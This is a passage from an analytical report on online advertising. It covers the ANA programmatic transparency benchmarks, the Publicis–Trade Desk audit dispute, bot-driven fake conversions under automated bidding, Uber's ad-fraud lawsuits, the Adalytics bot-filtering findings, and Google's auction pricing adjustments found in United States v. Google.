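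Advertisers had tried to block made-for-advertising (MFA) sites by name, using lists of some 4,500 sites. The ANA thought this was futile because new sites appear every day. It recommended that advertisers instead list the sites they want, and estimated that 75 to 100 trusted sellers would give access to thousands of good sites. The average campaign in the study ran on 44,000 sites, and one advertiser's ads ran on 222,534, but 3,000 sites supplied 86% of all impressions. In a subset of the data, ads on sites outside those 3,000 were 12% less viewable than ads on the top 500 and had twice the rate of invalid traffic.

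HispanicAd's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2024) reported that the share of spending going to MFA sites fell from 15% to 4% among 11 companies in the first follow-up. The share stayed between 0.4% and 0.6% during 2025, then rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, when ANA warned about a newer kind of MFA site filled with low-quality AI-generated material.

This is probably the clearest case so far of better information changing what advertisers bought. Buyers had a list of MFA sites, could see in the logs which impressions had run on them, and could act on this information without the platform's permission. But the companies in the follow-ups had volunteered to have their purchases examined, so they were more likely than most to act.

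### From 36 cents to 45

ANA turned the study into a regular benchmark in 2024. In August 2026, ANA (2026) announced that 45.1% of spending in the second quarter had bought ads that passed all its tests, which it called a record. The share was 52.3% for the better half of advertisers and 31.1% for the weaker half. This 21.2-point gap was slightly smaller than the first quarter's 21.9 points, which ANA (2026) described as the largest it had recorded.

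Whether 45.1% is a record depends on what ANA counts. For the third quarter of 2025 alone, ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2025) gives three figures:

- 39.0% for all spending, including streaming television.
- 47.1% for websites and mobile apps only.
- 68.8% for the median advertiser, in a calculation that doesn't subtract fees.

The 2026 record is for the measure that includes streaming television. The figure for websites and apps alone had already passed 45.1% a year earlier. Impressions in the 2023 study were mostly display ads, followed by video on sites and apps, so 47.1% is the fairer comparison with the original 36%.

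ANA multiplied the gain of about 11 points in that comparison by a $123 billion market to calculate that advertisers had recovered $13.6 billion. But that market includes streaming television, digital billboards and audio, where ANA had not measured the gain. Using the 39.0% figure, which at least includes television, would have given about $3.7 billion.

The advertisers in the benchmark changed too:

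| Quarter | Share that passed, with streaming TV | Advertisers who asked for their data | Advertisers whose suppliers released it for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 39.0% | 39 | 21 |
| Fourth, 2025 | 36.3% | 54 | 35 |
| First, 2026 | 43.3% | 86 | 66 |

Access to the study has improved, as the last column shows. In 2023 fewer than a third of the interested companies got in, and by early 2026 more than three quarters of those who asked could contribute data. But the number of contributors nearly doubled in the same quarter that the result jumped by seven points, while total spending rose only from $142 million to $160 million, so the newcomers must have been mostly smaller spenders. Some of the jump may reflect who joined rather than better buying, and ANA's quarterly totals can't separate the two.

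The figures for the two halves are even harder to interpret. ANA sorts advertisers by their result and then compares the results, so there will always be a gap, and it will tend to be wider when the advertisers are more varied. Between the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first of 2026, the better half fell from 56.7% to 54.0% and the weaker half from 37.5% to 32.1%, while the figure for the whole market rose from 36.3% to 43.3%. The whole can't rise while both halves fall unless ANA averages them in different ways. It may, for example, give large spenders more weight in the market figure. The halves are useful for comparing advertisers within a quarter, but not very useful for tracking changes between quarters.

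Much of the gap also comes from ads that nobody could measure. If every unmeasured ad in the first quarter of 2026 had been fine, the better half would have scored 62.1% and the weaker half 53.5%, shrinking the gap from almost 22 points to under nine. Some surely weren't fine, so the true gap lies between those two figures. Streaming television raises the unmeasurable share. In the third quarter of 2025, 21.5% of all spending went to unmeasurable ads, compared with 12.2% of spending on websites and apps.

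ANA's main lesson in the first quarter was that quality costs less. The better half of advertisers paid an average of $5.45 per thousand impressions, and the weaker half paid $7.40. The order reversed the next quarter, with the better half paying $7.90 and the weaker half $6.55. ANA also uses a measure called TrueCPM, which divides everything an advertiser spent by only the impressions that passed. On that measure the weaker half paid more in both quarters, but the gap shrank from more than 150% ($19.04 against $7.46) to about 16% ($13.80 against $11.94).

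ANA also cites the consumer goods company Kimberly-Clark, which cut its TrueCPM by 31.4% and got 45.7% more passing impressions per dollar. The two figures are equivalent, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.314) is about 1.46. The improvement is large, for an advertiser that had the logs and used them. Fiducia, the technology company that matches the records for ANA, has an interest in publicising such cases.

ANA's results come from volunteers, so they don't show what the average advertiser loses. Advertisers may have joined because they were already careful, which would make the results look too good, or because they suspected waste, which would make them look too bad. ANA also can't see the purchases of companies whose suppliers refuse to hand over the logs, and those could well be worse. But MFA spending fell from 15% to around 1% among volunteers who kept buying on the open web, so this spending was avoidable.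 The better half still used about 33,000 sites and apps each in early 2026, far more than ANA recommends, which suggests they could have improved too.

### The Publicis audit of The Trade Desk

A dispute about fees became public in March 2026, when Publicis Groupe, a French company that owns many advertising agencies, told clients it could no longer recommend The Trade Desk, the largest independent DSP. FirmDecisions, an auditor Publicis had hired, had examined The Trade Desk's fees and concluded that the company had failed the audit.

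One of the three complaints in Publicis's memo to clients was that The Trade Desk had applied its platform fee to its other fees, which Publicis said their contract did not allow. If a DSP charges a 10% fee, a client that buys $100 of media and $10 of data and tools would pay $10 on the media alone but $11 on the total. In the same proportions, a client that buys $10 million of media would pay an extra $100,000.

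The memo also alleged that The Trade Desk had charged for tools that it had switched on automatically for Publicis and its clients. Kendra Barnett of Adweek, which obtained the memo, reports that Publicis had seen no evidence that anyone had authorised the purchases. Many of the defaults described earlier, such as Google's search partners, were also switched on automatically, but here the advertiser allegedly paid an extra fee for the feature itself.

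According to Asianet Newsable, which quotes the memo, the last complaint was that The Trade Desk had not given the auditor what it needed to confirm that media and data costs were passed on to the client without a markup, as the agreement required. Publicis did not say it had found a markup.

The Trade Desk denied failing any audit. MediaPost's *Publicis, Trade Desk Battle Over Transparency, Hidden Fees* reports the company's claims that Publicis had asked for data it could not share without breaching confidentiality agreements with customers and partners, and that it had offered alternatives, some more detailed than the original request. Jeff Green, The Trade Desk's chief executive, wrote that "ambiguous audit rights" did not entitle one customer to see what all the others paid. Publicis replied that it had never asked for anything beyond the audit agreement, and that none of the alternatives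 resolved the auditor's concerns.

The Trade Desk also said it stood by contractual audit rights "based on customary accounting procedures", such as those of the four largest accounting firms (FirmDecisions is not one of them), according to MARKETING-INTERACTIVE's *The Trade Desk denies audit failure as Publicis warns clients against platform*.

A week later Omnicom, a rival agency group, told clients that it had commissioned its own outside audit of The Trade Desk in light of Publicis's findings. Mediaweek's *Omnicom orders Trade Desk audit after Publicis review* (2026) reports that Omnicom's initial review had found no impact on clients. The Trade Desk confirmed the audit and said Omnicom's reviews "have not identified any issues", according to Campaign Asia-Pacific's *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audits 'have not identified any issues'*.

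Some coverage confused Omnicom's routine monitoring, which found no issues, with a planned Big Four audit. The Indiantelevision.com article *The Trade Desk says Omnicom audit finds no discrepancies amid Publicis dispute* states under its headline that a Big Four review had found no issues, but its text describes that audit as still to come. The monitoring result is some evidence in The Trade Desk's favour, but it doesn't settle Publicis's complaints, because Omnicom had its own contract and may have agreed to different fees.

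Both sides had commercial interests of their own, separate from those of advertisers. The Trade Desk had been courting brands directly, which threatens agencies. Agencies often buy ad space in advance and resell it to clients at a markup, a practice called principal buying. Publicis told Adweek in 2024 that principal buying brought in only 1% of its US media revenue, though others in the industry regard Publicis as the leader in the practice. Dentsu and WPP, also agency groups, had reportedly left OpenPath, The Trade Desk's programme for buying directly from publishers, a few weeks before the memo. People close to both groups cited undisclosed fees.

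The Trade Desk's shares fell about 13% over the dispute, but buyers reacted more calmly. AdExchanger's *DSP-ite The Trade Desk Backlash, Buyers Aren't Budging* reports that rival DSPs contacted The Trade Desk's clients to advertise their own openness to audits, but most buyers were sceptical of them too. Although Publicis had accused The Trade Desk of hiding fees, buyers rated it the most open DSP on fees and data usage, giving it 8.8 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for Yahoo, 6.5 for Google and 5.8 for Amazon, according to Digiday's *The shifting tides behind Publicis and The Trade Desk's détente* (2026).

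On 12 June the two companies announced that they had addressed the differences "identified in the audit", and Publicis began recommending The Trade Desk again. They did not disclose the terms or confirm whether anyone had received a refund (Mediaweek, *Publicis resumes Trade Desk recommendations after audit dispute settled*). Digiday's sources said the companies had read the contract differently. Steve Boehler, who runs a consultancy that advises advertisers on agencies, guessed in Digiday's *Publicis and The Trade Desk settle their dispute* that "the advertiser is not the party that wins here". A Publicis client that had paid the disputed fees in 2025 could not tell from the statement whether it had been overcharged.

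### What a right to audit is worth

Publicis had an audit agreement and paid for an auditor, but still did not get all the answers. The confidentiality objection explains some complaints better than others.

| Publicis's complaint | What would settle it | Whose information it is |
|---|---|---|
| The platform fee applied to other fees | The contract and Publicis's own invoices | Publicis's and The Trade Desk's |
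| Tools switched on without consent | A log of who changed the settings on Publicis's accounts | Publicis's and The Trade Desk's |
| No proof that costs carried no markup | What The Trade Desk paid exchanges and data sellers | Also the exchanges', the data sellers' and perhaps other customers' |

Other customers' confidentiality gives The Trade Desk little reason to withhold anything on the first two complaints, because Publicis could compare its own bills with its own contract. The argument would then be about what the contract meant. Confidentiality is a strong objection only on the markup.

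A DSP buys from each exchange on behalf of many advertisers, so if it pays an exchange $40 million for a month's ads, that total doesn't show what the mattress shop's ads cost. To find out, an auditor would need either the other customers' bills or a record of each of the shop's impressions from both the DSP and the exchange. The second option is less intrusive. The auditor could pick 1,000 of the shop's impressions at random and ask the exchange what it charged for them. If the exchange charged $4.60 and the DSP billed the shop $5.00 for the same impressions, the DSP added 40 cents.

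That test depends on the exchange's cooperation, which ANA could not always get. It would also miss a discount that the DSP earned on its total volume. If an exchange gave the DSP back 2% of the $40 million at the end of the year, the impression records would still match, even though the DSP had paid less than it billed. Finding that discount requires examining the DSP's overall accounts, which necessarily include other customers' business.

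The usual solution is an outside accountant who sees everything under a duty of confidentiality and tells the client only whether its own bills were right. The Trade Desk seems to accept this in principle, since it named the big accounting firms as a suitable standard. But this makes the choice of auditor important, and the companies were still arguing about it after the audit. A contract that names the auditor, or the kind of auditor, and lists the records it may see would have avoided at least that argument. The contract could also entitle the client to a refund of any cost the DSP can't substantiate. Without such a rule, a DSP that withholds an embarrassing record is no worse off than one that provides it.

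The Trade Desk also pointed to its SOC 1 compliance. A SOC 1 report is an accountant's assessment of the controls that affect customers' financial records, so it can give some assurance that a billing system works as the company describes. It doesn't assess whether a particular fee was allowed under a client's contract, which Publicis disputed.

A more basic problem for most advertisers is that the right to audit may belong to someone else. Publicis held the agreement with The Trade Desk, so its clients learned about their own fees from a memo. In MediaPost's *Advertisers Urged To 'Quantify Exposure' In Wake Of Publicis-TTD Spat*, Tom Denford and David Indo of the consultancy ID Comms advised advertisers to find out whether they can audit a DSP themselves or only through their agency, and over time to move the main contracts into their own names. Reed Smith, a law firm that worked on the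 ANA study, gives similar advice. A small advertiser is unlikely to get such terms from a large DSP, and would struggle to pay for the audit if it did.

Regulators can require checks that no single customer could negotiate. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission let Publicis buy LiveRamp, a company that connects advertisers' customer data with ad systems, for $2.2 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Publicis faces five years of FTC oversight to close $2.2bn LiveRamp deal*, reports that Publicis must give rival agencies' clients neutral access to LiveRamp and commission an outside SOC 2 audit every six months. SOC 2 audits examine how a company protects and handles data, so they wouldn't catch a markup. But because the schedule is fixed, rivals' clients don't have to persuade Publicis to agree to each audit.

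## Fake clicks, fake installs and fake leads

Publicis and The Trade Desk argued about fees, which an accountant can check against a contract. Fraud is harder to audit because the records are false. An advertiser can pay the agreed price for a thousand clicks, with no hidden markup, even though bots made all of them.

Automated bidding can make losses from fraud much larger. A system bidding toward a target buys more of whatever traffic produces recorded conversions, so when bots fill in forms, it buys more bot traffic.

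### How bots raise their own price

Suppose the mattress shop counts showroom bookings as conversions and keeps its $50 target. About 2% of clicks by real searchers lead to a booking, so the target-bid formula gives $50 × 0.02 = $1.00 a click. A fraudster sets up a website that carries ads and sends bots to click them. The bots complete the shop's booking form after 10% of their clicks, so the formula gives $50 × 0.10 = $5.00 a click for that site. The bidding system receives only a record that a form was submitted, so it bids five times as much for a bot's click as for a real searcher's.

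Say the shop spends $3,000 a month, real clicks cost $1 each, and a third of the people who book buy a mattress. Few rivals want the fraudulent site's clicks, so the shop gets them for $2.

| | Before the bots | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on real searchers | $3,000 | $1,500 | $300 |
| Spent on the fraudulent site | $0 | $1,500 | $2,700 |
| Bookings by people | 60 | 30 | 6 |
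| Bookings by bots | 0 | 75 | 135 |
| Cost per booking on the dashboard | $50.00 | $28.57 | $21.28 |
| Mattresses sold | 20 | 10 | 2 |

By the second month the shop has lost 90% of its sales, but the dashboard shows more than twice as many bookings at less than half the cost. An owner who looked only at the dashboard would probably raise the budget. Even if the shop paid the full $5 a click, each fake booking would cost $50 and the campaign would look exactly on target.

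A person who bids $1 for every click also loses money to bots, but pays $1 per fake click where the automated bidder pays $5. That person's losses grow only as fast as the bot traffic, whereas each fake booking raises the automated bidder's estimate for similar visitors. Someone who phones the people on the booking list will notice the problem within days.

The formula does protect the shop against cruder fraud. If bots click but almost never book, the predicted conversion rate falls toward zero, and at 0.1% the bid is 5 cents. A manual bidder would keep paying $1 until somebody checked. Automated bidding therefore moves the risk from fake clicks to fake conversions, and the danger depends on how much it costs to fake the action the advertiser counts. A paid order is expensive to fake, but a bot can complete a form for almost nothing.

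### Spam leads in Performance Max

A lead is a possible customer's contact details. Lenders, law firms and builders often advertise to collect leads and then try to turn them into sales by phone, so they count a submitted contact form as the conversion. Search Engine Land's *Why Performance Max for lead generation often fails* warns that without data on what happens after someone submits the form, Google's systems tend to bring in a lot of spam from bots. The article draws on one practitioner's experience and notes that few lead-generation advertisers use Performance Max.

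*When "More Leads" Isn't a Win*, by the marketing agency Kontrolit, describes a case much like the mattress shop's. Conversions rose in Google Ads, but sales staff found that most of the leads were fake. The agency moved money into narrower search campaigns, strengthened its defences against bots, and checked every lead before reporting it to Google.

Full Stack PPC Dispatch's *PMax*, a newsletter for Google Ads specialists, reports that the same thing had happened earlier with search partners. Leads there were cheap "for a reason", and the only real remedy was to switch the partners off when a client complained, which Performance Max buyers usually couldn't do.

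These accounts come from people who manage a limited number of campaigns, so they don't show how common the problem is. Google's help pages are better evidence that it is real, because they tell advertisers how to deal with it. Google's *Performance Max best practices for lead generation* recommends qualifying questions on the form, a reCAPTCHA test to separate people from bots, and checks on the advertiser's own server. Google's *Answering Your Top Questions About Performance Max* adds that goals such as "qualified lead" or "book appointment" come with built-in protections against invalid traffic. An advertiser that files its form under another goal may be missing these protections without knowing it.

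Form checks only make faking harder. A more thorough remedy is to tell Google which leads became sales, so that the bidder counts sales instead of leads. The mattress shop was paying $3,000 for 20 sales, so it could set a target of $150 per sale. A real searcher has a 2% chance of booking and then a one-in-three chance of buying, so about 0.67% of real searchers buy. The bid for a real searcher is still $150 × 0.0067, or $1.00. Bots never buy a mattress, so their predicted sale rate and the bid for them fall toward zero.

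With this protection, the shop learns more slowly. The 30 conversions it needs before it can judge the campaign now cost $4,500 instead of $1,500, and a customer may take weeks to decide. A law firm that signs three clients a month would need ten months to reach 30.

Google therefore suggests bidding toward the latest step in the sales process that still happens often enough, such as a lead that staff have checked. Search Engine Land gives similar advice, but says the method works only if the advertiser keeps clean customer records and tracks offline sales properly. Small firms are the least likely to do either, and they have the fewest sales to report.

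### Uber's paid installs

The best-documented case of false conversions is Uber's, though it involved no automated bidder from Google or Meta. Between 2015 and early 2017, Uber bought ads for its app through Fetch, an agency owned by Dentsu. Fetch hired ad networks, which resell space on other people's apps and sites. *Uber sues Dentsu's Fetch Media for 'fake clicks'* (Parker, 2017) reports that, according to court documents, Uber had paid Fetch $82.5 million by March 2017, when Uber suspended the relationship.

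Uber wanted installs, and the tracking firm TUNE recorded which network's ad had come before each one. A network could therefore earn money by finding people who were about to install Uber anyway and making it look as if they had clicked an ad. AdExchanger's *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware* sets out several ways of doing this that Uber described in its later suit against one network, Phunware. Input's *Uber burned through $100 million thanks to digital ad fraud* adds a method that used battery-saver apps.

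| Method | What happened | What Uber's records showed |
|---|---|---|
| Click flooding | The network reported huge numbers of clicks that nobody had made | Ordinary installs, credited to the network |
| Automatic redirects | A web page sent visitors to the app store without a tap on any ad | A click followed by an install |
| Battery-saver apps | The app noticed a search for "Uber" in Google's app store and fired off a click | An ad click just before the install |
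| False placement names | A script replaced a banned site's name with one picked from a list of apps | An ad in an acceptable app |

In click flooding, a network reports clicks from so many phones that some of their owners will install the app anyway. If it reports clicks from a million phones, and 1% of their owners happen to install Uber that week, it can claim 10,000 installs without having shown anyone an ad.

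In one example from the suit, Phunware reported that clicks had come from the game Temple Run 2, when they had actually come from a porn search engine that redirected visitors to the app store. Uber also quoted an email in which one Phunware employee told another it was time to "spin some more BS to Uber to keep the lights on". Reed Smith (2021), the law firm that represented Uber, says it confirmed through evidence exchanged before trial that click flooding had produced most of the installs Phunware claimed.

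Uber paid Phunware per install. Paying only for results is supposed to protect the advertiser, but here it gave the network a reason to steal credit for installs it hadn't caused. Any buyer who ranked networks by cost per install would have sent more money to the ones that stole the most credit.

Kevin Frisch, who ran performance marketing at Uber in 2017, later described how the company noticed the fraud. According to indi.ca's *How Uber Discovered That 80% of Its Ads Were Useless*, Uber's ads kept appearing on Breitbart, and Frisch began shutting off ad networks to find the one responsible. Cutting 10% of the spending had no effect on new riders. Uber then turned off $100 million of its $150 million annual ad budget and, Frisch said, "basically saw no change" in app installs by riders. Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem* includes the same quote.

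Frisch's account doesn't establish that Uber lost the whole $100 million to fraud, though people often cite the figure that way. Some of those ads may have reached real people who already intended to install the app, which wastes money but isn't fraud. Uber was also very well known by 2017, so a new company that made the same cut might have lost far more installs. Uber's figure for Phunware is narrower. In *10 crucial lessons from the $6m Uber ad fraud settlement*, CHEQ, which sells anti-fraud tools, quotes Uber's conclusion that roughly 90% of the installs it paid Phunware for were organic, meaning the users had come on their own.

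Recovering the money took years. Uber sued Fetch in September 2017 and dropped the case on 22 December, saying it would pursue related claims in state court (dates from Mohammed (2018), *Advertising Agency Sues Uber Over Refusal to Pay For Mobile Ads*). Less than two weeks later, Fetch sued Uber over unpaid bills.

In June 2019 Uber sued five networks (Hydrane, BidMotion, Taptica, YouAppi and AdAction) and 100 companies it could not yet name. According to MediaPost's *Uber Refiles Suit, Alleges 100+ Ad Nets/Publishers With 'Tens Of Millions'*, Uber alleged that missing device identifiers and deceptive names had helped inflate click counts. The 100 unknown defendants suggest how little a large advertiser could learn about where its agency had spent the money.

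Phunware had also sued Uber over unpaid invoices, and Uber responded in July 2019 with fraud claims, seeking up to $17 million plus punitive damages. The case settled for $6 million, according to CHEQ.

### Bots that got past paid filters

Many advertisers now pay a verification firm a small fee per thousand impressions to keep their ads away from bots. The firm supplies lists or signals that a DSP can check before it bids. Buyers told AdExchanger, for *Adalytics: The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought*, that some advertisers spend millions of dollars a year on these fees.

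In March 2025 Adalytics, the firm behind the 2023 reports on Google, published *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*. It used the records of three crawlers, programs that visit web pages automatically, so it knew that every ad in its data had gone to a bot. Most fraud research has to guess which visitors are bots. The data covered more than two million websites over seven years.

| Crawler | What it does | Whether it identifies itself as a bot |
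|---|---|---|
| HTTP Archive | Records how web pages are built | Yes, and it has been on the industry's list of known bots since 2013 |
| URLScan.io | Checks pages for malicious content | Not by default |
| An unnamed company's crawler | Visits about seven million sites a month | No |

Thousands of brands had ads in these records. In June 2023, URLScan's bot loaded a page on msn.com and got a US Navy recruiting ad. The ad's code contained a label for DoubleVerify's bot avoidance service, which suggests that the Navy was paying to avoid such visits. Adalytics also found that a tool Integral Ad Science (IAS) sells to publishers mislabelled bots as human, 17% of the time for bots that openly identified themselves as bots and 77% of the time for URLScan's bot.

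The filtering firms argued that advertisers hadn't paid for the ads shown to bots, and mostly didn't deny that the ads had reached them. DoubleVerify (2025) said it removes bot impressions from the billable count after the ad has run, and that it had caught every impression in the Adalytics report for which it still held data. Of the 115 examples, 62 showed no sign of DoubleVerify's measurement. More than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, although Adalytics had called its work an analysis of "declared" bots.

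Integral Ad Science replied that it had classified URLScan's visits as invalid or low-value, and that outsiders can't tell its final decisions from the signals on a page. It also said publishers choose whether to block the bots it flags.

The Media Rating Council (MRC), an industry body that accredits measurement firms, took much the same view. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) explained that MRC standards require firms to filter bots out after an ad has run, not before the bid. Blocking a bot at once alerts its operator that it has been detected, and the operator can then test different disguises until one works. The council added that DSPs and exchanges, not the verification firms, decide whether to serve the ad.

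This is a good reason to be slow to block disguised bots, but a weaker one for crawlers that identify themselves. The council accepts that DSPs and exchanges could use the public lists of known bots themselves with little risk. The Wall Street Journal and Reuters already block such crawlers from their websites, and it seems reasonable for advertisers who pay extra for filtering to get at least the same protection.

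It is still unclear whether advertisers paid for the bot impressions. Adalytics wrote that log files and invoices from some of its clients suggested they had, but its published data come from the crawlers and include no billing records. It also said it was drawing no conclusions about scale or fault. Google told AdExchanger that its systems had "quite likely" marked the traffic as invalid before any invoice went out. The MRC audits how firms count impressions but says it has no insight into billing, so its accreditation can't settle the question. An advertiser with log-level data could compare the bot impressions with its invoices, but many can't get the logs, as in the ANA study.

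Refunding bot clicks also may not remove them from the bidding software's training data. If the shop gets its $2 back for a fake click but the fake booking stays on record, the software will keep bidding for similar clicks. An advertiser would need the seller to correct both the bill and the booking record.

The way filtering firms charge may also weaken their incentive to filter strictly. According to IAS material quoted by Adalytics, advertisers pay the filtering fee only on bids they win, so IAS earns nothing when its filter leads a DSP to skip an impression. This is convenient for advertisers, but it means a stricter filter earns less from the same auctions.

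Senator Mark Warner asked the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate the verification firms on the day Adalytics published. Shareholders sued DoubleVerify in May 2025 and withdrew the case that December, keeping the right to bring it again.

DoubleVerify sued Adalytics for defamation and false advertising. Adalytics answered that DoubleVerify did not dispute its main finding in the suit, that the customers' ads had gone to bots (MediaPost's *Adalytics To Judge*). On 27 April 2026 Judge Theodore Chuang let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that Adalytics had misled readers by implication, and dismissed one about interference with DoubleVerify's business. Judges have to assume at this stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't decide who is right about the bots. Chuang found the allegations about Adalytics' intent sufficient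 but not "overly compelling" (Tushnet 2026, *Despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*).

The suit depends partly on whether Adalytics publishes research to win customers. Its business has grown closer to the industry it criticises. In September 2026 BidSwitch, a network that connects more than 200 ad-trading platforms, began offering its sellers free Adalytics audits alongside its existing filters for invalid traffic. Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, asks whether an exchange can audit supply it is also paid to route.

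### How much traffic is invalid

Measured invalid traffic takes less than 1% of open-web spending by advertisers who use filters, according to the best current estimate. Other published figures are up to a hundred times higher, mostly because they measure different things.

| Who measured | What the figure counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| ANA, early 2026 | Open-web spending on impressions flagged as invalid | 0.2% to 0.5% |
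| DoubleVerify, 2025 | Impressions shown to declared bots or known data centres | Well below 1% |
| IAS, end of 2024 | Fraud in campaigns with filtering before the bid | About 0.7% |
| IAS, end of 2024 | Fraud in campaigns without such filtering | 10.9% |
| Akamai, a web hosting company, 2024 | All web traffic that comes from bots | 42% |

The IAS figures come from BestMediaInfo's *Integral Ad Science flags rising ad fraud, highlights role of optimisation*, which reports that unfiltered campaigns had 15 times as much fraud as filtered ones. IAS sells the filters, and advertisers who skip them may also be careless in other ways, so filtering probably doesn't account for the whole difference. The Akamai figure includes search engines' crawlers and other useful programs, many of which never load an ad.

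Forecasts of the money lost are even less precise. Adalytics cites a Juniper Research forecast of $100 billion a year by 2023 and a World Federation of Advertisers forecast of more than $50 billion by 2025. DoubleVerify points out that Juniper's figure refers to deliberate fraud, so it is of little use for estimating losses to harmless crawlers.

All the low figures count only detected bots. The industry separates general invalid traffic, which firms can find with lists, from sophisticated invalid traffic, which is disguised. The MRC thinks it "very likely" that a material amount of the second kind goes undetected. Adalytics recounts a 2016 experiment in which the researcher Shailin Dhar set up a website, bought bot traffic for it and installed several verification firms' code. IAS identified only 17% of the bots. At that detection rate, a measured bot share of 1% would mean a true share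 of about 6%. The firms have presumably improved since, but no one outside them can say by how much.

An advertiser also can't learn much about its own campaign from a market average. In an ANA study of 49 advertisers in 2017, one advertiser's campaign sent 37% of its ads to bots. An automated bidder that rewards fake conversions would tend to produce this pattern, with heavy losses in a few campaigns and a market average that looks harmless.

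## United States v. Google: hidden price changes and shrinking reports

Most evidence about Google's auctions comes from advertisers, who can see only their own campaigns. The main exception is the antitrust case United States v. Google, in which a judge reviewed Google's internal records and its executives' sworn testimony. This evidence showed that Google had raised the price of search ads for years through small changes to its auction, few of which it announced. Google had also cut back a report that advertisers used to check which searches they were paying for.

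The US Justice Department and 11 states sued Google in October 2020, and a second group of states sued that December. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. It had done so through exclusive contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Mehta treated the price changes and thinner reports as effects of the monopoly, and as signs that Google could ignore what advertisers wanted, but he did not rule that they were illegal in themselves. That limited what he was willing to order on advertisers' behalf a year later.

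### The score that sets the price

When several advertisers want to appear on the same search, Google gives each ad a score:

score = bid × predicted click rate − penalty

The predicted click rate is Google's estimate of how often people who see the ad will click on it. The penalty lowers the score of ads that Google expects to serve users badly. The highest score wins the top position, and the winner pays the lowest price per click that would still have beaten the ad below it. Setting the winner's score equal to the runner-up's and solving for the bid gives

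price = (runner-up's score + winner's penalty) ÷ winner's predicted click rate

Suppose that A bids $4 and B bids $3, and that neither has a penalty.

| | A | B | B, with its click rate raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Predicted click rate | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Score | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| What A pays per click | | $1.50 | $2.25 |

A wins and pays 0.30 ÷ 0.20, or $1.50. If Google raises B's predicted click rate to 0.15, A still wins but pays 0.45 ÷ 0.20, or $2.25. A's price rises by half even though its ad, its rival and both bids are unchanged.

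Google could raise the price further. A keeps the top position until B's click rate reaches about 0.27, at which point A pays nearly its full $4. At any price between $1.50 and $4, A would see that its ad won and that it paid less than its maximum. Google could also raise the price with a penalty. If it applied a penalty of 0.10 to A but not to B, A would pay 0.40 ÷ 0.20, or $2.00.

A is bidding in what looks like a second-price auction, where a rival's bid is supposed to set the price. But Google's estimates also help set the price, and A can't see B's bid or click rate.

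### Three ways to raise prices

Mehta's findings describe three adjustments that Google made to its auction.

Google called the adjustment in the example "squashing." It narrows the gap between the predicted click rates of competing ads, so a runner-up with a weak ad comes closer to the winner, who has to pay more to stay ahead. Advertisers with the most popular ads tend to lose the most because their high click rates had earned them the largest discounts.

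Format pricing applies to ads with extra features, such as additional links or a phone number. These make an ad larger and attract more clicks. Say that extra links raise A's click rate from 0.20 to 0.25. The price needed to beat B then falls from $1.50 to $1.20, because A's score has risen. Google earns the same $300 from a thousand showings as before, and A gets 250 clicks instead of 200. Google can instead charge for the extra features. If it keeps the price at $1.50, it earns $375, and at $1.80 it earns $450. (The real calculation is more complicated, but the extra clicks are what Google is charging for.)

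The third adjustment makes the ranking partly random. When the top two ads have similar scores, Google sometimes swaps them. Suppose C bids $3.00 and D bids $2.80, and both have a click rate of 0.20. C normally takes the top position and pays $2.80. With the swaps, C sometimes loses that position despite outbidding D, and can prevent this by bidding well above D. C's higher bid doesn't raise its own price, but D has an advertiser just below it and the same reason to bid more. If D goes up to $3.20, C pays $3.20, which is 14% more, because Google's swaps led D to raise its bid.

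In its trial slides, the U.S. Department of Justice quotes Jerry Dischler, then the head of Google Ads, agreeing that Google had "pricing knobs or tunings" that could affect the price of search ads. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, agreed that a monopolist selling through an auction could influence the result by changing the algorithm, but he was answering a hypothetical question, so Dischler's answer is more useful evidence.

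### Increases that looked like noise

Auction prices fluctuate constantly, so a deliberate increase is hard to spot. In his 2025 remedies ruling for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, Mehta repeated his earlier finding that Google tried to raise prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for ordinary fluctuations, or "noise". He wrote that the practice was intentional and that Google "took care to avoid blowback from advertisers". Dischler testified in 2023 that a change might raise prices by about 5%, and by as much as 10% for some searches.

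Suppose the mattress shop's average price per click usually moves by about 5% from one month to the next. A 3% increase would not stand out. Five such increases over two years would raise the price by almost 16%, which the shop would notice. But its competitors and its own ads would also have changed in that time, so it could not tell how much of the increase Google had caused.

Google can measure the effect far more precisely than the shop, which can only compare one month with another. Google tests changes on a fraction of its search traffic, so it can compare prices under the old and new rules in the same week, with the same advertisers.

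The findings also cite a study in which 85% of advertisers attributed changes in their click prices to their own actions, their competitors or the season. Those explanations were sensible and may have been right in any given month. But an advertiser who blames a competitor will bid more, and one who blames the season will wait. Neither will complain to Google or move money to another search engine, which would have made the price increases costly for Google.

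An automated bidder can make a price increase even harder to notice. In the earlier example, a mattress shop with a $50 target bought 1,000 clicks at $0.60 and another 1,000 at $1.30, and got 40 orders for $1,900, or $47.50 each. If Google's changes raise both prices by 10%, all 2,000 clicks would cost $2,090, or $52.25 an order. To stay within the target, the bidder buys all the cheaper clicks and only as many of the expensive ones as it can. The shop gets about 36 orders for $1,790, at $50 each. Its dashboard shows the campaign exactly on target with slightly fewer orders, and the owner will probably conclude that fewer people wanted mattresses.

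### Google's defence

Google's main answer at trial was that the price of a click means little without its value. If a click costs $1.00 and 2% of clicks lead to an order, each order costs $50. If Google matches ads to buyers better and 2.5% of clicks lead to an order, the price of a click can rise to $1.20 and each order costs only $48. The advertiser is better off, so on this view a rising price may show only that the product improved.

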